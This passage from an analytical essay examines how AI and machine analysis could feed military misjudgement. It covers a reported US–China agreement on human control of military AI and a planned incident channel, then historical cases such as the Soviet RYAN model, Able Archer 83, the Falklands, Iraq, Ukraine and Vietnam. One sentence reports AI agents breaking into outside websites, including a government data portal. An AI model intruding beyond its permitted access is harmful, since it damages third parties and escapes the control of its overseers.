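The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements after the talks included the agreement. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) According to Centrum.cz, China's summary mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific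 limits on military systems.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the US and Chinese governments still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough. They have not explained how either could check on the other. This would be harder than counting missile silos from a satellite photograph, because an outsider cannot see whether a person or a program approved a launch.

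Even if both sides kept the promise, it would address what Erskine and Miller call automated self-defence, in which a machine starts the fighting, but do little about bad AI advice to the people in charge. The operation against the cargo ship would have met Bessent's condition at every stage, because people read the report, believed it and sent the aircraft. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions must stay with people. He also said there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war.

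The two governments also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, alongside regular talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next talks would take place by November. Huxiu's author suggests that the ship incident led to the channel, pointing out that CNN published its story two days before negotiators met in New York. Neither government has made that connection, and the timing alone is weak evidence for it.

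An incident channel would help most when one side's AI did something that looked like a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents had already broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing could convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not an attack. A quick call might help if the caller knew what had happened and the listener believed the explanation.

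By late November the channel was still mostly a plan. Huxiu reported in September that the two sides had not settled who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report, and that China had not clearly said who would answer calls on its side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo explains that both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Otherwise the official who answers a call could know nothing about the incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

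The Shenzhen summit produced more promises of talks. China's account of the summit included a pledge of closer cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The United States, China and Russia also declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks, as Anews reports in *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026). The next round of US–China AI talks was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

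The US and Chinese armed forces have been working on a separate agreement about crisis communication. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a working group met for the first time in Washington on 2–3 November, although the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement. Hotlines may not stay open when relations worsen. The same report says Beijing suspended one in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to restore it until November 2023.

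## Historical cases of repression, misjudgement and reliance on machines

Long before modern AI, governments misjudged their enemies and trusted machines too much. Past cases can show how the steps in the argument connect, although none of the cases here includes every step. For each case, it helps to ask whether the state repressed its people, whether its leaders had bad information, whether they relied on a machine or a new technology, whether anyone at home could stop them, and whether they lost control of what followed.

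The closest match is RYAN, a Soviet programme of the 1980s in which a repressive government used spies and a computer to judge whether a nuclear attack was coming.

### The signs that RYAN looked for

RYAN takes its name from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, and some documents call it VRYAN. The main American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government declassified it in 2015 with parts blacked out. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, but it did not have the Soviet archives.

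Soviet leaders had some reason to worry. The United States was developing more accurate missiles, and NATO planned to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. Soviet planners calculated that these would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes. The Pershing II had a range of 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from there, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 km. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a CIA study, adds that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced RYAN.

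In spring 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new US administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He said their top priority was to give warning of an attack. A new KGB institute had until November to draw up instructions for officers abroad, although its staff asked for more time.

Some of the signs they chose made obvious sense, such as troops receiving protective suits, but others were stranger. The KGB wanted to know about movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings, and told its London station to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, found more examples in East German files, including unusually full car parks, officials leaving dinners abruptly and museums closing to move their exhibits. The KGB and its allies did not finish the list until 1986, when it had 292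 indicators.

A list of 292 indicators will almost always produce some matches. Suppose each indicator has a 5% chance of appearing in any fortnight for ordinary reasons (an invented figure). Officers would find about 15 matches in a typical fortnight when nobody was planning an attack (292 × 0.05 = 14.6). Forty matches might be a warning sign, but officers would need to know that 15 was normal to recognise it.

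### What the London station sent to Moscow

From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, none of the London officers who worked on RYAN believed that an attack was close, but they forwarded whatever fitted the list of warning signs. This distorted Moscow's picture of normal activity, which regular reports could have made clearer.

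In March 1984 the station sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. When the station reported a local blood donor campaign, which matched an indicator, Moscow praised the report as especially interesting.

The cables gave no specific sources, as was usual in the KGB, so a reader in Moscow could not tell that some of the intelligence came from a newspaper. The board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which made them more worried. Two officers complained to the head of the London station that Moscow was wrong about American plans, but the report does not say whether he passed the complaint on.

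KGB officers in London sent what Moscow had asked for and left out their own doubts, so their reports could together give a false picture even if each was more or less true. The distortion came from inside the KGB, since the British were speaking freely.

### A computer model of the balance of power

RYAN also included a computer model. According to the board, the KGB began using it in 1979, after telling the Soviet Politburo that it could not assess the balance between the superpowers without one. The model combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo received monthly reports.

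The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and measured Soviet power against it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | Dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The declassified text also contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had such a plan, and it could not tell how much the model influenced decisions.

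Because the score was a ratio, it would also fall if analysts overestimated American power. Suppose that the true figure was 45 and they put American power one-eighth too high. The model would then show

45 / 1.125 = 40

and the Soviet Union would reach the danger line without any real change. Somebody had to choose the 40,000 weights, so an error of that size would have been easy to make. The Second World War was also a poor guide to whether anyone would start a nuclear one. The board cites American simulations in which Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, could still deliver about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required. That is bad for a military planner, but about 1,500 warheads would be enough to deter almost anybody.

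The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because it looked scientific and almost all of them had trained as engineers. This appeal resembles automation bias, although nobody has shown that the leaders preferred the model to other evidence.

Miles doubts that RYAN was working in 1983. His sources from Eastern Europe describe a research project. That October, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about it had not yet been made. In 1986 officials still thought that the technology needed significant improvement. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, considered RYAN a waste of time.

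The two accounts may partly describe different things. The board describes an older model of the balance of power, to which the KGB added the search for warning signs in 1981. The documents Miles cites are mainly about using computers to analyse those signs. The model could have been running while the computer analysis was still only planned, but neither source confirms this.

### How dangerous was Able Archer 83?

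From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. The 1983 exercise tested new procedures and simulated forces moving from normal readiness through several stages of alert. In Soviet exercises, a surprise NATO attack had always begun under cover of a large training manoeuvre. Andropov, who now led the Soviet Union and was probably the only person able to order an immediate nuclear launch, was seriously ill.

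The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. They suspended almost all flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board had little doubt that the Soviets were worried but found it hard to gauge how worried. It concluded that the United States may have inadvertently placed relations on a "hair trigger". It also noted that US intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation. In 2015 the National Security Archive, a research group that fought for 12 years to have the report declassified, called the report the strongest evidence to date that the danger was real.

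Miles argues that the story of a near-war rests largely on the account of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow about the alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives. East German and Czechoslovak military reports treated the exercise as routine, and the Czechoslovak one gave it barely more than a page. An East German spy at NATO, Rainer Rupp, saw no preparations for war. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters, and Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention.

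Miles also points to the false missile alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in September 1983. The General Staff accepted his judgment at once, which is hard to explain if its officers were expecting an attack.

Both sides have gaps in their evidence. The board knew something of what Soviet forces did but little of what Soviet leaders thought. Miles relies partly on former officials, who have reason to deny that they panicked, and on allies whom Moscow did not tell everything. The accounts also disagree on dates. Miles says the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons, while the board says flights stayed suspended until the 10th. According to US documents that the State Department published in 2021, after Miles wrote, Soviet commanders ordered some fighter-bomber units in East Germany to arm aircraft with nuclear bombs.

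That order makes the alert look more serious than Miles allows. But commanders could have given it as a precaution, so it doesn't show that the Politburo expected a war. The evidence best fits a worried military and a political leadership that never came close to ordering a strike.

The risk then depended on how the Americans reacted. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness to match it. Software set to match an enemy's alert level would have raised it. The board says the officers in charge acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them what the Soviet moves might mean.

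American analysts misread the situation too, although none of them risked prison for speaking up. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought that analysts should instead have set out several explanations and weighed each by its probability and by the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the fear was real, that ignoring a real fear would cost 100 units of harm, and that taking a false one seriously would cost 5. (The numbers are invented.) The expected costs are

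ignore the fear: 0.2 × 100 = 20

take it seriously: 0.8 × 5 = 4

so it would have made sense to act as if the fear was real while believing that it probably was not.

The scare faded when the expected attack failed to come and some of the most suspicious leaders died or lost their posts. In January 1985 the acting head of the London station tried to discuss RYAN with a senior friend in Moscow, who answered with a swear word. Yet the programme lasted until late 1991, which shows that an intelligence service can keep supplying a system with information for years after its officers have stopped believing in it.

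### Argentina in 1982

The officers who seized power in Argentina in 1976 killed thousands of opponents. An official commission documented almost 9,000 disappearances, and human rights groups put the number as high as 30,000. On 2 April 1982 the junta invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims. General Leopoldo Galtieri, the president, thought Britain was very unlikely to fight and expected the United States to stay neutral. Britain sent a fleet, the United States supported it, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. About 900 people died.

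Many writers treat Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands as a diversionary war. Argentina's economy was in crisis, and trade unions held a large protest in Buenos Aires on 30 March, three days before the landing. Fravel's 2010 study, *The Limits of Diversion*, tests this explanation. If the junta wanted a distraction, its leaders should have been worried about unrest when they decided to invade, but Fravel finds little sign that they were.

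The officers had begun planning months earlier for a possible invasion later in the year, in case talks with Britain failed. In March, a quarrel over Argentine scrap-metal workers on the British island of South Georgia made them fear that Britain would send reinforcements, so they brought the date forward. They decided to invade on 26 March, before the protest. Fravel concludes that a territorial dispute in which time was apparently running out explains the invasion better than trouble at home. The officers may still have hoped that invading would make them popular.

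Repression explains only part of the junta's misjudgement. The junta kept the plan within a very small group, so diplomats who knew Britain well could not challenge it. But Britain had also announced that it would withdraw its naval patrol ship from the area, and a freely elected Argentine government might have drawn the same conclusion from the announcement.

The junta lost control of events soon after the landing. It had intended to leave a small garrison on the islands and negotiate, but once crowds had cheered the invasion and a British fleet was on its way, withdrawing would have been a humiliation.

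Insiders who can punish a leader are a check on war only if they oppose it. Galtieri's colleagues could remove him, and they did so within days of the surrender. They had not restrained him beforehand because the navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, wanted the islands even more than Galtieri did.

### Iraq under Saddam Hussein

After invading Iraq in 2003, American forces captured a huge collection of documents and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. Few other sources show so directly what people told a dictator. *Saddam's Delusions* (Woods, Lacey and Murray, 2006) draws on the documents and on interviews with captured officials.

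In 1982, when the war he had started against Iran was going badly, Saddam Hussein reportedly asked his ministers for frank advice. The health minister suggested that he step down for a while to make peace easier. Saddam had him killed. Other officials learned from this, and in the years before 2003 the heads of weapons projects reported progress that they had not made.

Saddam believed that France and Russia would prevent an American invasion, and that any invasion would stop before Baghdad. He was more afraid of a coup or a revolt, so he kept his commanders from cooperating closely, and during the invasion he was reluctant to destroy bridges that his troops might need to put down an uprising. Both precautions weakened his army against the Americans.

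Saddam's misjudgement also had causes other than his staff's fear. Coll (2024) argues in *The Achilles Trap*, which also draws on the recordings, that Saddam assumed the CIA already knew he had no banned weapons, so he took the American accusations for a pretext and saw little point in disproving them. Braver advisers might not have changed his mind. American intelligence agencies also misjudged, wrongly believing that the weapons existed, although their government did not rule by terror.

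The unchecked-ruler route best fits an earlier war, the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Saddam planned it with a handful of associates and used the Republican Guard, his most trusted troops. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, later said that he heard about the invasion only after it had begun. Saddam could bypass him without machines by giving the order to somebody else. A coalition led by the United States drove Saddam's forces out of Kuwait within seven months.

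### Russia's decision to invade Ukraine

On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, Vladimir Putin asked his Security Council on television whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated. Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin became so flustered that he supported absorbing the regions into Russia instead of recognising their independence. The meeting was a public performance, so it is weak evidence of how the two men talk in private, but it suggests that disagreeing with Putin had become difficult.

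Much of the Kremlin's intelligence on Ukraine came from the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB. Relying largely on Ukrainian and Western security officials, Miller and Belton (2022) report in the Washington Post investigation *Russia's spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed* that the FSB led the Kremlin to expect the Ukrainian government to collapse quickly. Yet polling for the FSB had found that 84% of Ukrainians would regard Russian troops as occupiers, and only 2% as liberators.

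Somebody in the Russian system therefore had good information. It is not known whether an official kept the figures from Putin, an official softened them, or Putin saw them and did not care. Only the first two possibilities would support the misinformed-ruler route.

In March 2022, American and British officials said that Putin's advisers were afraid to tell him the truth. Their governments oppose Russia and have not published the underlying evidence. The officials were talking mainly about how the war in Ukraine was going, so their claim is weaker evidence of what he knew when he started it.

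Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) studied the war's first months for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, and found that Russia had planned to defeat Ukraine in about ten days. To keep the plan secret, commanders told many units only days or hours beforehand that they were going to war. As in Argentina and Iraq, people who might have pointed out problems did not hear of the plan in time.

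Putin's own beliefs could be enough to explain the mistake. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and that belief may well have led him to expect little resistance. Egorov and Sonin's model, in which a ruler who fears betrayal chooses less competent advisers, fits what is known, but so does the possibility that Putin had competent advisers and ignored them.

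American agencies, whose analysts could speak freely, also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Much like Moscow, they overestimated the Russian army and underestimated the Ukrainians. Repression therefore cannot fully explain Moscow's misjudgement, though the Americans did not risk an army on their forecast. No public evidence so far suggests that AI or a computer model played any part in Putin's decision to invade.

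### Bombers that would win wars alone

Overconfidence in a technology played no part in these three wars, but it has a long history. In the 1920s the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that aircraft could win a war by bombing the enemy's cities, because terrified citizens would force their government to make peace. Takagi compares this with the PLA's hope of using AI to control an enemy's will. He notes that no country surrendered solely because of bombing in the Second World War, and that radar and anti-aircraft guns gave defenders ways to intercept the bombers. Japan is the hardest case for this view because it surrendered after two atomic bombs, but it had also faced a naval blockade and a Soviet declaration of war, and historians still disagree about which mattered most.

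Douhet was wrong to think that defenders could not shoot bombers down and that bombing would turn people against their governments, which it mostly did not. Engineers could have tested the belief about bombers in peacetime, but nobody could test the belief about people without bombing a city. Similarly, nobody could test a forecast that AI-made propaganda would break Taiwan's will without using such propaganda on Taiwan's people.

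Overrating a weapon can also make a government cautious. In 1937 British planners estimated that German bombers could kill 600,000 people in two months. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War. The exaggerated fear was one reason Britain avoided war over Czechoslovakia in 1938. Whether faith in a technology encourages war probably depends on which side a government expects to benefit.

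Takagi also warns against the opposite mistake. In 1940 France had many tanks that were better than Germany's but used them only to support infantry, and it lost to an army with a new way of fighting. He leaves open whether AI will be more like the tank or the bomber.

### A democracy misled by its own data

The United States misled itself with numbers in Vietnam even though it had a free press and elections. From January 1967, American advisers used the Hamlet Evaluation System to grade the security of about 12,000 South Vietnamese hamlets every month. They scored each hamlet on 18 indicators, such as guerrilla activity nearby, and gave it a grade from A for the safest to E, or V if the communist Viet Cong controlled it. Computers in Saigon turned the scores into tables and maps.

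At the end of 1967, the system showed about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people living in relatively secure places, and officials in Washington cited such figures as proof of progress. A month later, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. The attackers suffered heavy losses, but the scale of the fighting shocked Americans who had heard for months that the enemy was weakening.

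The hamlet grades had many of the faults found in reports to a dictator. An adviser could be responsible for dozens of hamlets and rarely spoke Vietnamese, so he depended on local officials who wanted to show progress. The grades also reflected on his own work. Villagers who feared both sides had good reason to hide their opinions from an American adviser. A democracy fighting a war abroad can therefore collect the same kind of falsified data that a repressive government collects from its own people.

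In 1970 the military introduced a version that was harder to manipulate. Advisers answered factual questions, and a computer calculated the grades with a formula they did not know. The computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a score and rounded it to a whole number (Dell and Querubin, 2018, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*). Planners used the grades to help decide where to bomb.

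The rounding created something close to an experiment. A hamlet that scored 2.49 and one that scored 2.51 were almost identical but received different grades and therefore different amounts of bombing. By comparing such hamlets, Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity. Planners had better data on where the insurgents were strong, but it did not show them that their response was helping the insurgents.

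American combat troops arrived in 1965, two years before the system began, so it did not cause the war. It also recorded setbacks, including a fall in the share of people in relatively secure places to about 60% after Tet. Americans who distrusted the figures could say so, and reporters and senators contradicted the official account. In March 1968 President Lyndon Johnson cut back the bombing of North Vietnam and announced that he would not run again. But free criticism corrected the official account sooner than it ended the war, and American troops stayed for five more years.

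### A dictator who stayed out

Francisco Franco's government executed tens of thousands of people during and after the Spanish Civil War, which ended in 1939. Yet Franco kept Spain out of the Second World War, apart from sending volunteers to fight the Soviet Union. In October 1940 he met Hitler and asked for French colonies, food, fuel and weapons in return for joining the war on Germany's side, but Hitler refused these terms. Soon afterwards Luis Carrero Blanco, a naval officer on Franco's staff, advised him in writing that war would be disastrous while Britain could still blockade Spain.

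A dictator could evidently receive unwelcome advice, at least when it came from a loyal man and did not threaten his rule. Spain was also so hungry and exhausted after its civil war that its weakness was hard to hide. Luck helped too, because Franco might well have joined the war if Hitler had met his demands.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Repression | Bad information | Reliance on a machine or new technology | Weak domestic limits | Loss of control |
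|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, RYAN | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Miles disputes how far | Yes | No war, but some risk in 1983 |
| Argentina, 1982 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, as officers shared power | Yes |
| Iraq, 1990 and 2003 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Russia, 2022 | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes | Yes |
| United States in Vietnam | Not a main cause | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spain, 1940 | Yes | Less than in the others | No | Yes | No war |

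These cases cannot show how often the chain occurs, because most of them are known mainly because they went wrong. Historians look for bad advice after a defeat but seldom after a success. Hardly anyone asked what Putin's advisers had misjudged when he seized Crimea in 2014 with very few casualties.

Suppose 90 of 100 repressive governments have bad information, and five of those 90 fight disastrous wars. Someone who studied only those five would find repression and bad information in every case, and would miss the 85 governments that had both but avoided such wars. To learn whether bad information made war more likely, a researcher would have to compare the rate of five in 90 with the rate among the ten well-informed repressive governments.
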